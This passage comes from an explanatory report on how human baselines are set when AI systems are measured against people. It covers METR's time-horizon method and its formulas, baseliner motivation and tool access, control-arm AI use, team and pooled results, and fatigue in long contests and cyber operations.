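Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models. Given the eight-hour limit, they expected a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. By that standard, o3 was already ahead of the baseliners in spring 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, although METR's 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20.

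The expected horizon of eight hours was too high. In the cap example, half of the people finish a task with a true median of eight hours, but its recorded length is only 4.3 hours, so even people who never gave up would have a measured horizon of 4.3 hours. The cap can't explain the rest of the gap, because about 98% of such people would finish in time on a task with a recorded length of 1.5 hours. Nearly all the failures on tasks of that length must have come from quitting, mistakes or a lack of skill.

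One reasonable argument for taking the 1.5 hours seriously is that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary standard, and nobody has shown that people meet it on long tasks of this kind. If people succeed at 20% of 16-hour tasks, an AI system that succeeds at 34% of them is better than they are, even though its 50% horizon is much shorter than 16 hours. On this view, it is more useful to ask how long a task has to be before people become more reliable than the AI, and a fixed success rate makes AI look further behind than it is.

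METR says the human figure is artificially low. People could earn more by moving on, some got bored, and many failures seem to have resulted from the payment scheme. Kwa and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the human horizon directly with the models' horizons.

A calculation shows how much depends on participants' motivation. Suppose the human group has a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, an AI system has one of five hours, and the odds of success for both fall by a third each time task length doubles. Now suppose that better-motivated people would do no better on one-minute tasks but would succeed at half of the 16-hour tasks.

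| Task length | People as measured | Better-motivated people | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 83% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 74% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 63% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 50% | 34% |

The AI system is ahead of the people as measured at every task length, and it would stay ahead on tasks of any length if the same pattern continued. It is ahead of the better-motivated people only on tasks of up to about 33 minutes, although its own results are the same in both comparisons.

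METR is probably right that its baseliners could have done better, since they had little to gain by persisting. But it has not measured how much better, and an improvement from 20% to 50% on the longest tasks is only an assumption. Some baseliners failed because they lacked expertise, which better pay would not have fixed unless it also attracted different people. The uncertainty matters less for stronger models. An AI system with a 16-hour horizon would beat even better-motivated people on every shorter task, leaving only tasks that take people more than two working days in dispute.

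## Which tools people may use and what they already know

Even a patient, well-paid baseliner will be slow without a search engine or on unfamiliar code. A study's tool rules and choice of participants can therefore change the human result as much as its time limit does.

### What counts as the same tools

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both sides the same instructions, answer format and external tools. METR comes close to this on its software tasks, where its baseliners and AI agents work through the same platform with the same computing resources for each task. Most of the tasks don't involve images, and all the HCAST tasks can be solved by editing text from a command line, so people gain little from being able to see a screen. In the university penetration test, by contrast, the professionals and the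 agents had the same kind of virtual machine, but the agents had more trouble with a graphical interface.

The same tool can also help one side more than the other. Banning internet access for both sides would handicap a programmer more than an AI model, because the model has already learned much of the public documentation that the programmer has to look up.

In a trial of AI help, the tools the control arm can use affect how useful the AI looks. Hong and colleagues gave neither arm any training in how to use the laboratory equipment, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. If the control arm had been limited to written sources, AI would probably have looked more useful. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard asks developers to report resources including internet access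 and biological design tools.

AI assistants are the hardest tools to make rules about, because the system under test is often one itself. On the HCAST software tasks, Kwa and colleagues discarded human attempts that used forbidden AI tools, but participants could use AI on the eight-hour RE-Bench research problems. The average human score that an agent had to match on RE-Bench may therefore reflect AI help. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the scores upwards, which would make the models' time horizons slightly too short. The effect was probably small, because RE-Bench dates from 2024, when AI assistants could do much less of this work, but people using today's assistants would score far higher.

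Letting participants use AI on every task would undermine the time horizon as a measure of progress. Suppose a task takes a person four hours alone, but an AI agent can do it in 10 minutes and the person needs another 20 to write the instructions and check the result. With AI allowed, the recorded task length is half an hour. Another four-hour task that the agent can't do would still be recorded as four hours. As AI improved, the recorded length of each task it became able to do would shrink, so the measured horizon could stay near half an hour while AI became much more capable.

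Other researchers choose which tools to allow based on the skill they want to test. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to compare judgement about experiments, so they allowed AI for coding but not for that judgement. They gave people and models the same coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and didn't tell it whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

Human participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, could use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also with Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The AI agent under test scored below the better of the two on most tasks, and on three tasks it scored no higher than either person. Taking the better of two attempts makes the human results look stronger, and the scores provide little evidence of what people can do without a coding agent. The results suggest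 that this AI agent couldn't yet replace a person who already had a coding agent.

### Keeping a control arm away from AI

Many search engines now display AI-written answers above their results, so participants can get AI help without looking for it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the control group used Google with its AI features disabled, and the researchers blocked the major AI websites. They accepted that students don't normally search this way. The other group had ChatGPT but no search engine, so the experiment compares ChatGPT with Google search. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group internet access as well, so their experiment shows what AI adds to internet access.

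Hong and colleagues also enforced their ban more strictly than most. Participants used laptops and phones supplied by the study, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked known AI tools, including AI answers in search engines. Participants in the control arm could read discussion forums but not post questions. However, the trial lasted eight weeks, and only a rule stopped people from asking a chatbot at home. By their own reports, only four of the 76 broke it.

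Bans work less well when participants are unsupervised. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied reviewers for a major machine-learning conference. One group was not allowed to use language models, except inadvertently through tools such as web search. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of this group said they had used one anyway, even though the conference rejected reviewers' own papers if it caught them breaking its rules.

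*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of the control group in an online experiment used AI. The researchers had direct evidence for 6% and suspected another 7%, participants who left the page and whose word count then jumped. The gap in AI use between the two groups was about 70 percentage points, instead of the 100 that perfect compliance would give. If AI helps all its users equally, comparing the groups as assigned would show only about 70% of the benefit. Cheating explains a little under half of the shortfall, and the rest comes from people who were offered the AI and didn't use it.

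A much larger study found little AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their work on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. About 68% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

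This is reassuring for short online surveys but less so for baselining. Longer and better-paid submissions were more likely to involve AI, and the analysis left out any that lasted over two hours. A baseliner who faces a hard eight-hour task with a bonus for success has more reason to cheat. Participants on Prolific also risked little by using AI, since researchers paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited it and they had decided whether to pay.

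One of the specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted AI studies with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. The specialists suggested several remedies:

- Give participants restricted laptops, and block AI websites on the network.
- Keep the two arms apart, for instance by scheduling them at different times.
- Monitor the control arm, and remove people who break the rules.
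- Offer an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to using AI without losing pay.
- Design the pay so that following the rules is worthwhile.

Removing control participants who broke the rules by using AI can create a new bias. If they were the ones struggling, the control arm looks more able without them, and the benefit of AI looks smaller. It is safer to report the results both with and without them, as Hong and colleagues did.

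### When skilled people won't work without AI

Stricter enforcement doesn't help if people refuse to take part, as METR found when it repeated its early 2025 trial of experienced programmers. The original trial had found a 19% slowdown with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. They listed over 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, and the programmers recorded how long each one took. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

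METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the recorded times aren't always for equal work.

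Holding back tasks could lower the time saving that a trial measures. Suppose each programmer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and that AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%. If every programmer held back the four tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving would be only 10%. If 40% of programmers did this and the rest submitted everything, it would be 30%. METR thinks the bias is limited because a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be affected. But the trial also misses the AI enthusiasts who refused to join.

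METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", but also says the new data suggest that recent models speed programmers up materially. The evidence for this speed-up comes more from what programmers told METR, and from the likely direction of the bias, than from the measured times.

Higher pay might bring some of these people back. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Taken literally, someone who earns $100 an hour would want about $29 more to work without AI. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and some people named more than their whole estimated salary. It still expects that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI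 grows.

METR is also considering other designs. It could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would make it harder for programmers to select tasks but would probably drive away more of the people who rely on AI. It could also run shorter, more intensive experiments or set the tasks itself. Assigned tasks would stop programmers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but they would often involve code that the participants don't know.

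The same reluctance may affect groups recruited for direct comparisons with AI. People who agree to work without AI may be unusually sceptical of it, and after years of using it, many people may be out of practice at working without it. A no-AI group recruited in 2026 may therefore do worse than similar people would have done in 2021. Without such a group, researchers have to estimate how people would do without AI. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the output of engineers who used AI, it had no timings for engineers working without it, so it relied on what it calls noisy estimates from AI judges.

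### Contractors and maintainers on the same code

Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained the code, using five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's own repositories. They split one issue into two tasks. The contractors tried only some of the tasks. Three AI models attempted every task, with 5 to 12 runs each.

The maintainers graded the contractors' and models' solutions as if reviewing a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

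| Task | Maintainer time | Contractor time (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

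The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The real gap on issue 8 is larger than the measured one, because the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes. On the second part of issue 9, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

Contractor time predicted the models' results better than maintainer time. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files and took the maintainers less than five minutes. It was among the easiest tasks by maintainer time, but the models failed it in about 30 attempts.

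A rough calculation for o1, which had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, gives the same result. It assumes that the model's odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. For the four tasks with both maintainer and contractor times, it predicts an average success rate of 73% using the maintainer times and 38% using the contractor times. The model's actual average score was 0.43.

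Four tasks are too few to settle the matter. Even if the maintainer times were the right measure, o1 would have had about a 30% chance of succeeding at no more than two of the four, counting its two high scores as successes. Adding the two tasks without contractor times lowers that chance to about 12%. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may do much better on unfamiliar code.

The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and methods. One of their questions was "what is bootstrapping again?", about a common statistical technique. The models knew these things but struggled with the wider context of a real code base. The time contractors take might therefore stop predicting whether models succeed if models get better at handling context, or on projects where the tools are familiar but the code is complicated.

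The experiment also shows why AI may save an insider little time. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade one solution. For a five-minute fix, even a correct AI solution would save them only about a minute and a half, and a wrong one would slow them down. A contractor who needs 81 minutes for the same fix has much more to gain. This may partly explain why AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's first trial, who were working on projects they knew well.

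METR advises readers to treat a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Dividing o3's 110-minute horizon by 5 to 18 would give 6 to 22 minutes of an insider's time. That correction is probably too large, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas the repository tasks came from ordinary work. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times shorter than an average engineer's.

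### Choosing the right comparison

People working without AI are the best comparison for tracking progress over many years or measuring how much AI adds to what people could do before. OpenAI's 2025 safety thresholds use reference points of this kind. As quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one threshold concerns how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Another compares a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers with their 2024 baseline.

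If researchers compare each new model only with last year's tools, every increase in risk may look small even when the total is large. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, and a fixed reference point helps with it. However, researchers can't recruit people from 2021, so they have to imitate that year's conditions by blocking AI.

Comparing an AI system with people who have today's ordinary tools is more useful for current decisions. A company that already pays for a coding agent, for example, needs to know what a new one would add. Results from such comparisons go out of date quickly, so Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend describing the tools or way of working that the AI would replace. They also suggest agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings to make studies easier to compare.

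Researchers have to choose participants' prior knowledge separately from their tools, and each combination suits different questions.

| | Without AI | With today's ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomers** | How is AI progressing on self-contained tasks? How much does AI add to what novices could do before? | Should a company give a one-off job to an AI agent or a freelancer? Does a new model help novices more than existing ones do? |
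| **Insiders** | How much has AI sped up an experienced team? | Could an AI agent take over the team's work? |

METR's time horizons mostly compare AI with newcomers who work without AI tools. They are weak evidence about whether an AI agent could take over from an experienced team, because the team knows its own code and probably has AI tools.

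## Working alone or together, and working tired

Members of an experienced team can also share the work, but people in most human comparison groups work alone, mainly because of cost. If four people spend eight hours on a task as a team, the researchers pay for 32 hours and get one result. If the same four people work separately, the researchers get four results and can see how much people vary.

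Solo results are also easier to interpret. A task that takes one person 10 hours is 10 hours long, but if a team of four takes 10 hours, its length could be 10 hours or 40, depending on whether elapsed time or paid time matters. This problem grows with the length of the work. One of the main researchers on METR's time horizon study points out that the study's tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

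### The best person, the pool and the team

The simplest way to set a standard from individual results is to take the best one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes an AI system that attempted the 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. A gold medal required 361.12 points and the top contestant scored 498.27, so the system was 174 points above the gold cutoff but only 37 above the top contestant.

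The best individual gets harder to beat as the group gets larger. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51. An AI system that beats the best of two baseliners may therefore score far below the best of a hundred similar people.

Pooling means counting everything that at least one person achieved. In the university penetration test, Lin and colleagues found that the ten professionals together discovered 49 distinct flaws, although no one had more than 13 valid findings. The better version of ARTEMIS had nine, which is 69% of the highest individual count but only 18% of the pooled count. But the pooled findings took about 100 hours of work, so a fairer comparison would be with the combined findings of ten ARTEMIS runs.

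The pooled total was high because the professionals rarely found the same things. Based on each person's share of valid reports, they submitted 69 valid findings, of which only 20 were repeats. Most of the group found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people.

Even so, all ten missed a flaw in an old server that both versions of ARTEMIS exploited. Modern browsers couldn't load the server's login page because its encryption was out of date, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and set its download tool to ignore the problem. Adding more people to a pool doesn't help much if they all work the same way.

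People whose results are pooled don't learn from each other as teammates do. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each of three people can do only one step, a different one for each person. They could succeed as a team, but if they work separately they all fail, and so the pool fails too. A teammate could also have followed up the directory server that one of the professionals noted but never returned to.

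A pool can also do better than a team would. Its members don't have to meet, and it gets credit for a correct answer even if the other members would have argued against it. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, a study of group decision-making, notes that groups often struggle to beat their best member, or even their average member. The causes it lists include unequal participation and people making less effort in a group.

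It is hard to say whether the gains from dividing the work would outweigh the extra coordination in a long project, because laboratory tasks for groups can be very small. In *Better together?*, an experiment on group work, the harder task was to assign nine students to six rooms under eight constraints. Dividing up a network of 8,000 hosts would probably bring larger gains than dividing up that task, but a month-long project would also need far more coordination.

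### Mathematicians in teams

Epoch AI is one of the few organisations to have compared an AI system with real teams, using FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT with about 40 participants, some of them exceptional undergraduates and others subject experts. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The winning team received $1,000.

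The event took place on 30 March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* (2025). The AI system was OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models at these problems.

| Standard | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% | 5 |
| Best team | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% | 8 |

The model solved more problems than the average team, one fewer than the best team and three fewer than all the teams combined. Epoch AI considers the average too low as a human standard because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects, and the combined score too high because it gives people "multiple shots on goal" while the model had only one. It estimates human performance on these problems at 20–30%, so it is unclear whether o4-mini was ahead.

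The time limit also restricted how much team members could work together. A team that tackled every problem as a group would have had less than 12 minutes for each. If the members split up, one person could spend 47 to 59 minutes on each problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, so a team that wanted to try everything had little time for discussion. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time. The model took only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

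Epoch AI also estimated how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same method predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human estimates are doubtful too.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three difficulty tiers that the competition had drawn on, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Only one problem separated o4-mini from the best team, so a single faulty question among the 23 could have changed their order.

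Pooling can also make AI look stronger. By October 2025, AI models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Like the pooled human score, this figure combines results from multiple attempts, so no single run had to solve that many.

At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, both sides worked in groups, with an ensemble of OpenAI models competing against teams of university students. The ensemble solved all twelve problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved eleven of them and an experimental model solved the hardest, which no human team solved.

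### A ten-hour contest and an exhausted winner

People working for many hours also get tired. The best-known example from a contest with AI is the July 2025 heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming competition in Japan. In a heuristic contest, participants write a program to score as high as possible on an open-ended problem. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave participants ten hours for one problem and required them to work alone. An OpenAI system competed under the same conditions without human help.

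Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points to the AI system's 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) quotes him as saying he was "completely exhausted" and "barely alive" by the end. The ten hours were not the only cause, as heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that he had apparently hardly slept during three days of competitions.

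Despite his exhaustion, Dębiak overtook the AI system late in the contest. The system led for most of the ten hours, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), although The Decoder reports that it lost its early lead around the middle. Dębiak might have won by more if he had been rested, but one person's result isn't enough to show how much tiredness hurts performance.

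AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lasted two days and barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. This made it easier for people to sleep, though they may still have been allowed to work overnight. OpenAI's system won easily, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The system was a year more advanced and the problem was different, so the defeat isn't evidence that a night's rest makes no difference.

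OpenAI's system also made good use of a long session. In the seven-hour algorithm final the next day, it needed about three hours to solve one problem and even longer for another, after several failed attempts. If newer agents keep making progress for hours instead of stopping early, people have to keep up with them while getting more tired.

### What studies of hackers measured

In *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, Dykstra and Paul of the US National Security Agency measured fatigue in working hackers. They collected 361 surveys from 126 operators, who rated their tiredness before and after an operation. Fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12% over operations that lasted 5.12 hours on average.

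These percentages are shares of a 20-point scale. *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, Paul and Dykstra's slides on the same research, shows average fatigue rising from 6.19 to 9.47. This increase is 16% of the scale but 53% of the starting level.

It is less clear that tiredness made the operators worse at their work. The slides show fatigue and frustration building up after five hours, but almost no correlation (0.032) between an operation's length and how well operators thought they had done. C4ISRNET's *How long is too long for a cyber operation* (2018) reported that performance drops after five hours, which the slides don't support. Self-ratings are a weak measure of performance, though, and Dykstra and Paul suspect that a workplace where failure is not an option affected these ratings.

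Nobody assigned operators to long or short operations at random, so the surveys also can't separate the effect of long hours from the effect of hard operations. Paul and Dykstra advise organisations to review their policies on breaks, but they did not test whether breaks help.

A controlled experiment would give everyone the same task and total hours, but randomly assign some people to work straight through and others to take breaks or return the next day. Aviation researchers already vary fatigue on purpose. A study by USAARL, a US Army laboratory, combined sleep deprivation with different workloads in simulated flight. Similar experiments with programmers or hackers would show how much tiredness affects their results in long sessions.

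Studies of hackers over full working days come closer to the conditions of AI comparisons. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 61 people attacked a simulated company network for 16 hours over two days. The study tested whether planted distractions, such as fake administrator accounts, would lead attackers to make predictable errors of judgement. One participant interacted with more of these traps towards the end. Fatigue may explain this, but the participant may also not have reached the traps earlier, and Beltz, Chen and colleagues call for more research.

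Progress through the network would have been a poor measure of fatigue anyway. Most participants never got past the second of 12 levels, so a tired person could not have made much less progress than a rested one.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes public records of every participant's commands, along with hourly questionnaires that asked about mood in the later rounds. Each participant worked alone on a separate copy of the network. Researchers could use these data to check whether people repeated failed commands more often late in the day and whether they recovered overnight.

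They would have to allow for practice, which can hide fatigue. Someone who knows the network by the seventh hour may work faster despite being tired. In *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025) had participants do each trial twice, and varied the content of the simulated networks so that people would benefit less from the first attempt.

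Few comparisons between people and AI measure fatigue. The main results of the penetration test and the FrontierMath competition include no measure of it, and the evidence from AtCoder is mostly the winner's remarks.

### A flaw in the test or a real difference

Whether fatigue makes a comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is for. If a company has a week to do a job, nobody needs to do it in one exhausting session, and a test that forces people to do so underestimates them. If the job is to stop an attack already under way, people may have to work through the night, and machines have a real advantage because they don't get tired.

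Suppose a person produces one unit of work an hour for five hours, after which output falls by 10% with each further hour. Suppose also that an AI system produces 0.9 units an hour for as long as it runs. These numbers are invented because the NSA research measured how tired people felt, not how much they produced.

| Working pattern | Human output | AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Both work for ten hours without a break | 8.7 | 9.0 |
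| The person works five hours on each of two days; the AI works for ten hours | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| The person works five hours on each of two days; the AI runs throughout (29 hours) | 10.0 | 26.1 |

The AI system wins the first comparison only because the person gets tired. When the person can rest and both sides get the same active time, the person comes out ahead. But a person who starts at 9:00 one day and finishes at 14:00 the next has taken 29 elapsed hours, and the AI system can work for all of them.

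AI systems can also get worse over long runs, though not from fatigue. Lin and colleagues list poor management of the model's working memory among the weaknesses that kept earlier hacking agents from running for long. A constant rate of 0.9 units an hour therefore overstates the output of some agents.

A team can avoid much of the problem by working in shifts. If fresh people took over every five hours, they would produce 29 units in 29 hours and beat the AI system. That assumes each person can pick up the work instantly. There would be five handovers, and if each one took an hour, the team would produce only 24 units, fewer than the AI system.

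## How human completion times become a time horizon

METR uses the completion times of people working alone to calculate a 50% time horizon for each AI model, then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. Some errors in the human times change only the horizons, while others also change the trend.

### From timed attempts to a fitted curve

METR first gives each task a length, either the geometric mean of people's successful times or an expert's estimate.

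AI agents then attempt every task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks allow only those two results, but some have a continuous score. For those, the pass mark is the baseliners' target score or, on RE-Bench, their average score. Kwa and colleagues tried giving partial credit instead, but they think it overstates what recent models can do, because it is easier to average 50% on a task than to match human performance in half of the runs.

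The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

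The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With β = 0.6, doubling the task length cuts the odds by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

A program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks from the same family resemble each other, so each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. Sixteen variations on one puzzle therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

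Two data points are enough to do the fit by hand. Suppose a model passes 95% of five-minute tasks and 60% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 19 to 1.5, a factor of 12.7, while task length grows 48-fold. The slope is log 12.7 / log 48, or 0.66, and the 50% horizon is 4 × 1.5^(1/0.66), or about 7.4 hours.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average that can include some tasks the AI system always passes and others it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

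Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to log h against release date for models from 2019 to 2025 and found that horizons doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or about seven months. METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

### The horizon at other success rates

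Solving the odds equation for t gives the task length at which a model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. METR's March 2026 estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. If the slope is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A steeper slope brings the two horizons closer together.

| Success rate | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 0.87 |
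|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 seconds | 3.7 minutes |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours | 59 hours |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope in the original study as roughly 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so the slope becomes 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87. The 80% horizon is then about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Using 0.6 in the formula would make the 80% horizon half as long as it should be.

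The figures at the extremes are mostly extrapolation. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so both 20% horizons in the table are longer than any task tested. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. According to the January 2026 note for METR, measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

Because a single curve has to fit all the results, performance on very easy tasks affects the horizon for hard ones, and doing better on easy tasks can even lower it. Suppose the model in the hand-fitted example improves from 95% to 99% on five-minute tasks, and nothing else changes. Its 80% horizon rises from 54 to 97 minutes, but its 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, falls from 7.4 to 5.8 hours.

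Counting more short tasks as successes can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Other models' 50% horizons changed much less. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the task suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

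The shared curve also weakens one argument for the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for 50% horizons. But if β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and must double at the same rate. The agreement therefore mainly shows that slopes changed little between 2019 and 2025, and is not a second measurement of progress.

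### Which average to take

Suppose three people complete a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4 hours, and the arithmetic mean is about 4.7 hours. If the slowest person had taken 80 hours instead of 8, the geometric mean would be 8.6 hours and the arithmetic mean 28.7 hours, so one very slow person raises the arithmetic mean far more than the geometric mean.

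Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times roughly follow a lognormal distribution and the geometric mean predicts the models' results better. It also suits the fitted curve, which uses the logarithm of task length. Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to the January note for METR.

That figure is about what one would expect. With the lognormal spread of 0.78 used earlier for the eight-hour cap, the arithmetic mean would be on average 22% higher than the geometric mean for tasks with three successful attempts, and 26% higher for tasks with four. The two means are the same for a task with only one success.

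The arithmetic mean is better for a manager budgeting for a hundred such jobs, since total hours depend on it. METR's choice is sensible for ranking tasks by difficulty, but average labour costs will be higher than the horizon suggests.

The choice of people whose times are averaged can matter much more than the type of average. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) calculated horizons from a website of mathematical problems that people solve with the help of programming. The site lists the fastest solvers of each problem, so Holmes and Schmitt could take the geometric mean time of the fastest one, five, twenty or fifty solvers.

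| Solvers averaged | Typical human time | GPT-5.4 horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 0.43 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 hours | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 50 | 3.25 hours | 107.1 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

The AI results are the same in every row. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are level if only the fastest solver counts, but GPT-5.4's horizon is almost three times as long if fifty solvers count. Gemini also overtakes Claude. The order can change because including slower solvers adds more time to some problems than to others, and so changes which problems count as long.

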